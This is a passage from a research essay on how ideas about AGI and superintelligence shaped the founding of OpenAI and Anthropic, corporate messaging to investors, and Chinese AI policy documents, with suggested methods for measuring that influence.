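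Without these ideas, the founders might well still have started some AI laboratory. Google and Facebook were already competing for researchers, and Brockman reported that Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Altman liked ambitious technology and had money and contacts. But the laboratory would probably have been an ordinary start-up rather than a charity, and Musk would have had less reason to promise to cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that other donors didn't provide. By OpenAI's count, he gave less than $45 million in the end, and others gave more than $90 million. Without the fear that AGI would have a single owner, OpenAI would probably have looked quite different, started later or not started at all.

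The trial added sworn testimony to the emails. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Musk's account that OpenAI essentially came out of an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, in which Page called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's. That account gives Page a larger role than Bostrom or Yudkowsky, though the argument only makes sense between people who already took superintelligence seriously. Altman also testified that OpenAI was founded partly out of concern about who would control AGI, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Claims that opponents in a lawsuit agree on are usually true, but both men benefit from this one because fear for humanity is a more flattering motive than ambition.

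The verdict doesn't help explain why the founders started OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late. A week earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had found no decisive evidence among the documents, but it was assessing Musk's legal claims. The documents are about as good a source on the founders' fear of DeepMind as a historian could hope for.

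Musk now thinks the plan may have backfired. *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, July 2026) reports him saying that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, sped up the race he had hoped to slow. Admitting a mistake makes him more credible, but he also competes with both companies.

### Anthropic

Seven leaders of OpenAI left around the end of 2020 and founded a rival company, Anthropic, the next year. The messages released in Musk v. Altman reveal little about why, because most are Musk's and he had left OpenAI's board almost three years earlier. The main evidence is what the founders have said since. Dario Amodei has said in interviews that the group believed both that models would keep getting better with more computing power and that this made work on safety essential. He has also said that it is more productive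 to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's.

These accounts are retrospective, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe its founding as principled, since safety is a large part of how it distinguishes itself from OpenAI. Older records partly support the accounts. Altman thanked Amodei "especially" for comments on the 2015 posts about dangerous machine intelligence, so Amodei was discussing the subject years before he had a commercial reason to do so. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded AI safety work, led Anthropic's first big investment round, of $124 million, in 2021.

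Amodei's belief in computing power could have led to a new company on its own, because people who know how to build a valuable technology often leave to build it themselves. That belief doesn't explain as well why this particular group left together or why Tallinn invested. Without the safety ideas, some of the seven might still have founded a company, though probably with different colleagues and investors, and others might have stayed.

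The interviews also don't explain how the founders reconciled starting a competitor to OpenAI with its 2018 charter. In the charter, OpenAI warned against "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to help a safety-conscious rival that got close to AGI first. People who accepted that reasoning had a motive to avoid creating another competitor. The founders may have decided that OpenAI no longer followed its charter, or that a careful company at the frontier would do more good than harm. Their emails from 2020 could show which, and whether they considered the effect on the race at all.

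### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the text reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), he credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was in a better position to know some of these things than others, though people often quote the tweet as a confession for the whole field.

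He knows what interested him in AGI, and the 2015 posts, which mention AI in a box and thank the head of MIRI, support his account. He wasn't involved in funding DeepMind, so what he said about that is hearsay. It may be well informed, because Thiel was a part-time partner at Y Combinator and could have told him the story. The Future of Life Institute, which posted OpenAI's launch announcement, also lists Thiel among OpenAI's first donors.

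Altman should know the claim about OpenAI best, but the emails give it the least support. The correspondents in *OpenAI Email Archives* mention DeepMind constantly and never mention Yudkowsky. He may still have influenced them, since people seldom name the writers who formed their assumptions, and much of the planning happened in conversation. Altman may be right if he meant that OpenAI's founders wouldn't have worried about AGI without Yudkowsky's years of writing. But if he meant that Yudkowsky directly affected the decision in 2015, there ought to be some trace of it.

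Altman also had reasons to exaggerate. Yudkowsky had been publicly accusing people like him of endangering everyone, and Smoking Robot read the post as Altman retaliating. Crediting a critic with speeding up AGI embarrasses the critic and makes OpenAI look less responsible for it. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it, which could have been praise, mockery or both. Altman's general honesty also came up at the trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that he had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman told the court that he believes he is honest.

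Yudkowsky certainly doesn't want credit for OpenAI's launch, which he has written "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He could believe that and still have helped cause the launch. Some people online say he has admitted helping to cause it, but they don't quote him. A clear admission in his own words would be stronger evidence than Altman's remark.

### The thinner record for governments

Researchers can follow OpenAI's founding almost month by month from May to December 2015, but they have no comparable record for governments. For the American commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project, they have the finished text and an account Michael Kuiken gave some months later. For the 2022 chip controls, they have interviews with former officials, but not the internal technology strategy from 2021.

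Some of the gap will close as governments release their records. US law generally lets the public request a president's records five years after the administration ends, but the president can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years. For the Biden White House, that means January 2030 and January 2037. British departments normally transfer their files to the National Archives within 20 years, so the drafts of the UK's 2021 strategy may not appear until 2041. Until then, the availability of the companies' emails is not a reason to conclude that safety ideas influenced companies more than governments.

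The OpenAI emails contain one lead on government. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed, and set out a path from non-profit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)". That same year, Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", whereas Musk's worry was that China would take OpenAI's work. Any notes the officials kept of the briefing would show which of these two concerns they heard.

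## AGI language in earnings calls, shareholder letters and fundraising

OpenAI's founders wrote frankly to one another about AGI while deciding whether to start a laboratory. Since then, they and their competitors have had to explain AGI to investors, who want to know how it will make money. Much of what companies tell investors is public. Listed American companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and most hold a quarterly earnings call, on which executives present results and take analysts' questions.

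### Searching earnings calls

Data companies sell transcripts of earnings calls, and the simplest studies count how many contain a given word. Butters (2025), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*, found "AI" on 306 calls held between 15 September and 4 December 2025 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The five-year average was 136, according to Estrada (2025), in *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade*. Such a count measures how fashionable AI is, but it doesn't help trace AGI language, because a supermarket that uses AI to order vegetables adds as much to it as a company trying to build superintelligence.

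Counts can also rise for mundane reasons. Axios' *OpenAI is the hot buzzword on corporate earnings calls* reports that OpenAI came up 19 times on one Microsoft call, up from three on the previous call, partly because Microsoft had to explain a loss of about $4 billion from its share of OpenAI's losses. Analysts can also raise a count by asking about topics executives would rather avoid. Briefly's *Talk of an 'AI bubble' is exploding on earnings calls* reports that "AI" and "bubble" appeared within five words of each other in 42 transcripts from the last quarter of 2025, up from five in the previous quarter. Hudson Labs, which sells software for analysing financial documents, has counted mentions only in executives' prepared remarks, which excludes analysts' questions.

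A much better model is the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). The bank's economists took about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 companies between 2000 and 2025 and extracted every sentence with a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the sentences on either side. The search was deliberately broad, so it also caught remarks about a "productive meeting". They then used a language model to assess each sentence in context and discard those that weren't about a company's productivity. The model labelled the rest by whether they involved AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the speaker meant the past, present or future.

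By the end of 2025, AI came up in roughly 15% of the productivity sentences, compared with almost none before ChatGPT. About 95% of the AI sentences referred to future gains, compared with three-quarters of the other productivity sentences. A word count would have shown the growing interest in AI but not that nearly all of it concerned the future. The economists don't report checking the model's labels against a person's, which would have been worthwhile because the model was small.

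### Counting AGI

Nobody appears to have published a sound count of AGI mentions on earnings calls. The best substitute is an index of written filings by the investment website The Motley Fool. *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) covers SEC filings from January 2023 to mid-October 2026. It counts "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" and three variants of "superintelligence" only where a company is discussing its own business. It found 29 companies using these terms, 21 of which first did so after June 2025. Fourteen described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk.

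Of 515 large companies, 437 mentioned AI in the annual reports they filed in 2026, but only Meta used any of the AGI terms there. Seven of the 29 companies in the index are that large, so the six besides Meta must have used the terms in earlier annual reports, quarterly reports or press releases filed with the SEC. If they mostly used them in press releases, companies may be more willing to use the terms in publicity than in documents their lawyers have reviewed line by line.

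The figure of 29 can't be turned into a share without knowing how many companies The Motley Fool searched, and the index leaves out what executives said aloud. To count calls, a researcher could use the St. Louis Fed's two steps. The first search should be broad, adding phrases such as "human-level AI" and "smarter than humans", and it will return many irrelevant results. On a tax software company's call, "AGI" means adjusted gross income. Ag Growth International, a Canadian maker of grain-handling equipment, calls itself AGI. Meta has a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, so its executives may say "superintelligence" when they are only discussing salaries. Since September 2026, a government contractor may say "super intelligence" only because its customers have to use the term.

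In the second step, a language model would label whether each passage concerns AI that matches or exceeds people, whether the speaker expects, sells, fears or dismisses it, and whether an executive or an analyst raised it. Two people should check a sample, including passages the model rejected. The result should be the share of calls that qualify, out of all calls by the same set of companies. The numbers may still be small. If 1% of 500 calls in a quarter qualify, that is five calls, and a rise to eight could easily be chance.

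### What a false statement costs the speaker

A claim is better evidence of belief when getting it wrong would be expensive. This table runs roughly from the cheapest kind of document to the most expensive:

| Document | Example | What a false statement puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private pitch | Anthropic's 2023 fundraising deck | The trust of a few investors, and a fraud claim if it misstates facts |
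| Keynote | Masayoshi Son on superintelligence, 2024 | Mostly reputation |
| Earnings call | Mark Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Shareholder lawsuits, with some protection for forecasts |
| Prospectus | Anthropic's October 2026 filing | Damages to people who bought shares, even for an honest mistake |
| Contract | Microsoft and OpenAI | Whatever money or rights depend on the wording |

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete statements in annual reports can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in the 2024 fiscal year. But US law protects a listed company's forecasts if it gives investors proper warnings, and nearly everything executives say about AGI is a forecast. Executives therefore face less legal risk when they predict superintelligence on an earnings call than when they misreport last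 quarter's sales. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

The threat of lawsuits also makes sincere people cautious. CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, reports more than 20 cases of Fortune 500 companies hedging their hopes for AI with "no-assurance" language. So the absence of AGI from a prospectus is weak evidence that the company doesn't believe in it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company believes the leaders in AI will soon be impossible to catch. Perhaps 70% of companies that believed this would say so in a private pitch, but 50% of companies that didn't believe it might say it too, because it attracts money. Finding the claim in a pitch would then raise the probability only to 58%. In a prospectus, the figures might be 20% and 4%. Finding the claim there would raise the probability to 83%, and not finding it would lower the probability to about 45%.

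### From the pitch deck to the prospectus

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes plans for a model ten times more capable than the best then available that would cost $1 billion over 18 months. In its pitch deck, as TechCrunch quoted it, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

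This resembles the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, applied to a market instead of the world. Anthropic's founders knew the safety community's version, but investors have long liked companies that competitors can't catch, so the wording is weak evidence of where the idea came from. The founders were also giving investors a reason to fund an AI race, whatever their own fears about one.

The prediction can be partly checked because it has dates. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, writes that developers and commentators presented the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as a credible competitor near the frontier. That counts against the deck's prediction, though the "subsequent cycles" have barely begun.

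Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, made a prediction that is much harder to check. He told an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that artificial superintelligence would exist by 2035 and be 10,000 times smarter than a human brain. The prediction has a date, but nobody knows how to measure "10,000 times smarter". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI attracts investment for so long because its promises lie in a vague future where nobody can test them. This fits Son's prediction better than it fits Anthropic's deck. The argument is theoretical, though, and Son has since put tens of billions of dollars of SoftBank's money into OpenAI, so he evidently believes in the business, whether or not he believes the figure.

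On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. On an earnings call later that day he defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). This is close to Bostrom's meaning, but Zuckerberg had a very different use in mind, in which everyone would have a superintelligence to help with their own goals, including being a better friend. He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, which is the first step in Good's argument, but he didn't go on to discuss an intelligence explosion or anyone's lasting dominance. He described the danger as "novel safety concerns" that Meta would have to manage.

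Other executives have treated danger similarly. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and found that the executives commonly acknowledged risks as a preamble to proposing more technology. He makes no claim about how this affected audiences.

A researcher reading Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public should look first for the prediction from the 2023 deck. If Anthropic repeated it, the company took a legal risk. A warning that competitors might overtake the company would mean much less, since nearly every prospectus has one. The most useful passages would be those where Anthropic uses a belief about AGI to explain a financial decision, such as how much to spend on computing before it is profitable.

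### The AGI clause

Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the early versions of the contract. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology up to, but not including, AGI. OpenAI's non-profit board would reportedly decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in 2023, and according to The Information, a technology news site, the contract then defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

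The clause excluding AGI from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI is evidence against O'Sullivan's claim that ideas about superintelligence explain Microsoft's investment, because a company paying for AGI would be unlikely to agree to exclude it. Microsoft would lose little by excluding AGI if it thought AGI would never exist, and it could expect to make plenty of money from ordinary models. The clause is better evidence of what OpenAI believed, since OpenAI wanted it, though OpenAI might also have valued a way out of the partnership.

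Lawyers need a test that a court can apply, so the profit figure doesn't show that either company equated intelligence with money. Outside the contract, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used "AGI" quite differently. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and around the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". OpenAI reportedly used up $8 billion in cash that year, so it was far from meeting the contract's definition.

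In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, and Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own. Negotiating for those later models suggests that Microsoft thought AGI was possible, although it may only have wanted to keep a dispute over whether OpenAI had reached AGI from cutting off products it depended on. If Microsoft did come to believe more in AGI after 2019, the success of ChatGPT could explain the change as well as any argument about AGI.

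### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that companies would spend enormous sums on chips, data centres and electricity on the way to superintelligence. The same year, he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to invest on that basis. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Fortune reported in 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. It reportedly gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year, while the S&P 500 rose about 6%.

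Aschenbrenner has clearly adopted the idea, since he built a business on it. Large funds must disclose many of their American shareholdings every quarter, so researchers can compare his trades with his words. The disclosures can come up to 45 days after the quarter ends and omit short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. More fundamentally, someone who expected a boom in ordinary AI, with no AGI, would have bought many of the same chip and power companies, so the fund's returns are weak evidence of whether he was right about superintelligence. Bets that would pay off only if AI took over most human work would be much more informative, as would letters explaining the trades to the fund's investors.

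The fund redirected some money, because its backers would otherwise have invested it elsewhere. But buying existing shares from other investors gives a chipmaker no new cash, and $1.5 billion is less than 0.04% of Nvidia's value alone, which Kahn puts at more than $4 trillion.

The fund also changed the essay's argument. A hedge fund can't make much money from the essay's advice on security and control, so this one mainly offers investors the forecast of spending.

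### Jensen Huang's AGI

Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been inconsistent about AGI. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could build a technology company worth $1 billion, a definition few AI researchers would accept, and asked Huang when it might arrive. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, noting that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

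On an earnings call in August, Huang dismissed AGI milestones as senseless. PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Is Already Productive, Not Just Promising* (2026) reports his argument that AI was already doing productive, profitable work. Days later, on 6 September, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Duprey's *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (2026) explains that he was responding to news that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, links the claim to his commercial interest.

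He declared AGI on a podcast and on social media, where a mistake has few consequences, and talked about profitable work on the call. That fits the ranking of documents, but the evidence covers only one man over six months, and he may just use "AGI" to praise a product. A coder dating Nvidia's adoption of the idea would record that the company adopted it in March, dropped it in August and adopted it again in September.

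### Whether the language moves money

Economists measure how news affects share prices with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then treat any departure from that around the event as the reaction:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it follows the market. If β is 1.2, the drift is negligible and the market rises 1%, the share would be expected to rise 1.2%. If the share actually rises 4%, the abnormal return is 2.8%.

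Meta's shares rose by as much as 11% in late trading on the day of Zuckerberg's letter, but Meta had just reported better results than investors expected. Readers would credit the AI vision for the rise if they saw only the full headline of *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg laid out his AI vision* (Gerut, 2025), or the earnings if they saw only the Axios headline. An event study of the whole day couldn't separate the two effects. But the letter came out before the call, as Forrester's *Meta* (2025) confirms, so a researcher could examine prices in the hours between the letter and the results. The effect of Huang's September post is harder to isolate because he wrote it on a Sunday, American markets stayed closed on Monday for Labor Day, and by Tuesday investors were also reacting to GPT-6 Astra itself.

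Averaging across many companies makes a share-price reaction easier to detect. If a typical share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2.5% over one day, the standard deviation is about 4.3% over three days, and about 0.8% for the three-day average across the 29 companies in The Motley Fool's index. An average reaction smaller than about 1.6% would then be hard to tell from chance. The real uncertainty is larger because companies often report in the same few weeks.

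The existing studies examine releases of new AI models rather than what executives say. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed in the days around major releases. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines government bonds because share prices also depend on expected profits. Yields on long-term US bonds fell around the dates of 30 releases from four companies, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected general AI sooner.

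This suggests that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but it doesn't show what they expect from it. In the simplest theory, people who expect to be much richer, or to be dead, have less reason to save, so expecting either rapid growth or extinction should push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations for the fall in yields and say their data can't decide between them. Their result also leaves unclear whether writers on AGI influenced investors, who may have formed their views from the models themselves.

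Some evidence suggests that talk alone raises share prices for a while, though it concerns AI in general rather than AGI. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied listed Chinese companies and found that how much a company talked up AI didn't predict how much it later invested in AI. Companies that exaggerated most had unusually high returns for three to six months and unusually low returns over the following six. The gap between talk and investment was wider among companies that had trouble raising money, as one would expect if they were talking up AI to attract funding.

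Stock gains and spending can also come before the talk about AI. Estrada reports that S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI on their calls in late 2025 had gained an average of 13.9% since the end of 2024, against 5.7% for the rest. Since 30 September, shortly after those calls began, the gains were 1.0% and 0.3%, so most of the difference arose before the calls and can't be a reaction to them, though the companies may have talked about AI on earlier calls too. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that growth in capital and research spending among listed companies came entirely from the largest ones that were positive about AI. Their optimism may have led them to spend, or they may have been explaining to shareholders why they had already spent.

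Of the 29 companies that use AGI language in filings, 21 began doing so after June 2025, when the investment boom was already under way. Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about AGI before they raised most of their money, so the language may well have helped them raise it. But their investors could also try the models. A memo an investment firm wrote before buying shares, explaining its reasons, would show how much weight it gave to the language and how much to the models.

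## Whether Western ideas about AGI entered Chinese planning

The American commission that called for an AGI Manhattan Project assumed that China was already in the race. If Chinese planners were pursuing AGI, they might have picked up the goal from Western writers or companies, or reached it on their own. If they weren't, American officials had adopted a mistaken idea about China's goals. Chinese documents are the obvious place to look, but it can be hard to tell whether an official is writing about AGI.

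### A term with two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general", often in the sense of fit for many uses. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that translators choose between "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. A ministry that promotes 通用人工智能 may therefore want a machine that can do anything a person can, or just a program that can do several different tasks, such as answering letters and reading X-rays.

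William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, think people make too much of the difference between the Chinese term and "AGI". They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel's, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as AGI. Their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers used the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. However, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, also published by CSET, translates the term as "General Purpose AI".

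Wang's intention is weak evidence of what an official meant when drafting a plan in 2026, because the official needn't have known it. Whether the plan adds "AGI" in brackets to the Chinese term is better evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a plan's drafters had in mind AI that matches people. Perhaps 90% of drafters who meant that would use the Chinese term, but so might 50% of drafters who only meant versatile AI. Finding the term then raises the probability to 44%. If 30% of those who meant AI that matches people would add the brackets, and 3% of the others would, finding the brackets as well raises it to about 89%. The two best-known official sentences on the subject, from 2023 and 2026, don't have the brackets.

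If Hannas and Chang are right about Wang, the Chinese word came from the small circle of researchers who wanted to build AGI, not from the people who warned about it. The word's appearance in a Chinese document is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that the drafter had encountered AI safety writing.

### Which Chinese sources count for most

The Chinese policy texts with the most authority are those the leadership has approved collectively, such as five-year plans, decisions of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and the published summaries, or readouts, of meetings of the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body. Plans from the State Council, China's cabinet, have almost as much authority. Ministers' signed essays, articles in party journals and comment in state newspapers have less. Scholars and company founders may be well connected, but they can't commit the government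 to anything, though Western commentators often quote them as if they spoke for the state.

Politburo study sessions deserve special attention because they leave a record of which experts the leaders heard and on what topics. CSET's translator says the Politburo holds one roughly every six weeks, and that an outside expert lectures on the topic before or after Xi Jinping speaks. In October 2018, the Peking University professor Gao Wen lectured at the first session on AI. A researcher can read what Gao had published by then to see what he might have told the leadership about AGI. Some sessions later affect policy. For example, a ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 session, according to ChinaTalk.

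The most authoritative texts are usually the worst for tracing an idea's origin, because so many officials have edited them that little distinctive wording survives. A researcher can learn more by finding a phrase's first appearance in a scholar's article or a city's plan, then dating each step of its move into more authoritative texts.

### The official texts in order

The table gives a judgement on four texts. The third column concerns AGI itself, whatever the drafters called it.

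| Text | The word | The idea | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, July 2017 | In a list of research topics | Doubtful | High, for AI as an industry |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | Yes | Possible | Moderate |
| AI+ initiative, August 2025 | No | No | High, for adoption |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Yes | Probable | Low |

The State Council's 2017 plan did the most to convince Americans that China was racing. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council wants a "first-mover advantage" and aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan's targets are commercial, though a reader who knows Bostrom might take this language for a bid for lasting dominance. It calls for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. Obsolete put the first figure at about $190 billion, which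 is below one forecaster's estimate for the American AI market alone in 2030. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* points to the plan's phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence", which is one item in a list of theories to research.

The plan's opening section also warns of risks to jobs, privacy, law, social stability and international relations, and calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI. Chinese officials often call a technology controllable when it doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, so the phrase may not reflect the safety community's worry about control. A researcher should count it as a match only if the passage concerns AI that acts against its makers' wishes.

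In late April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for paying attention to 通用人工智能, building an innovation ecosystem and preventing risks. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* describes this as apparently the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi. The state-run *Economic Daily* then defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", a definition that doesn't require AI to match people at anything. ChatGPT's success is enough to explain the timing of the Politburo's statement.

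The city of Beijing's follow-up plans treated the shortage of computing power for large models as urgent and, as Heide noticed, encouraged research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐). The last two characters ordinarily describe lining things up, such as text on a page, so their use here is good evidence that the term was borrowed. The most likely source is technical work by American companies, because OpenAI had described the training method behind ChatGPT in very similar words. Chinese officials seem to have encountered part of the safety community's vocabulary as engineering terminology.

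Two years later the emphasis had moved to using AI. The translated readout of the Politburo's second study session on the subject, CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications" in its title. DigiChina's *Forum* places the session in the context of DeepSeek's successful models, American chip controls and economic pressure at home and abroad, any of which could have put AI on the agenda without ideas about AGI. That August the State Council issued the AI+ initiative, a plan to spread AI through the economy. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* links the plan to the government's need for higher productivity as its resources shrink. If China's leaders had thought AGI would decide the balance of power, they would probably have mentioned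 it at least briefly, even in a plan about adoption.

The 15th Five-Year Plan encourages work on agents, robots and other technologies, then calls, in half a sentence, for exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. Readers of *LessWrong* argued about this in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. One thought that such a brief mention in a 140-page document meant the drafters didn't understand the subject. Another preferred to translate the term as "general-purpose" AI rather than AGI, and pointed out that it had appeared in Chinese plans since 2017. Someone replied that a five-year plan usually affects the promotion of provincial leaders, so it commits resources in a way the 2017 plan did not.

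The verb "explore" is a clue missing from the discussion. By March 2026 anyone could use AI that was general-purpose in the weak sense, so there was no need to explore how to reach it. The drafters more likely meant something that didn't exist yet. If so, the plan includes the idea of AGI, but it sets no date or budget and doesn't suggest that China must get there first.

### Possible routes from Western writing

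Chinese readers have had direct access to the safety community's arguments for years. A Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2015. Less than a day after the launch of *AI 2027*, the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan published a long summary, which soon appeared on the websites Sina Finance and The Paper. The headline was about a superintelligence taking over the world in 2027, but the summary's timeline left out everything about China, even though rivalry between the United States and China drives much of the original plot. The editors may have been avoiding a sensitive subject.

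Officials drafting the 2017 plan had other reasons to think about AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. The State Council completed its plan on 8 July 2017, so Ke's defeat probably came too late to prompt it. The matches showed that AI could do impressive things, but they wouldn't have introduced officials to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

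The White House published reports on AI in October 2016. In one of them, a Chinese official would have found Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, along with advice that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. The 2017 plan notes that major developed countries were making AI a national strategy, which suggests that its drafters had read documents of this kind. A lecture translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* likewise lists the strategies of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia. The foreign message easiest to find in these texts is that China needed a plan for AI because other governments had them.

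Chinese researchers often differ from Western ones on how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that enlarging language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly through robotics, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion in software. She suggests that each side favours the route that suits its strengths, since China has a deep robotics supply chain but few advanced chips. If a Chinese plan describes AGI as something that learns through a robot body, its drafters more likely got that idea from these scientists than from Good or Bostrom.

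Company founders are a stronger link to Silicon Valley. In a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke of his commitment to building AGI. The start-up Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, and CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarises an NBC News report on Alibaba's public embrace of both AGI and superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and describes Chinese companies as convinced about AGI but not about superintelligence. These founders follow American laboratories closely and have certainly been exposed to their ideas, but none of this shows that they have persuaded the Politburo.

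American talk of an AI race may itself have spread the idea to China. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This influence would be circular, because American fears of losing an AI race took off after China's 2017 plan, which Chinese officials had drafted partly in response to other countries' strategies.

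### Is China racing to AGI?

Many specialists believe that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as useful to a huge number of industries. Sheehan thinks Americans, unlike China's leaders, ask whether each new result means AGI is close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution finds that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* makes much the same case. So does the Chinese scholar Di, who contrasts China's pragmatic path with speculative breakthroughs toward AGI in *China's AI Strategy*. It is unclear whether Di is describing the policy or defending it.

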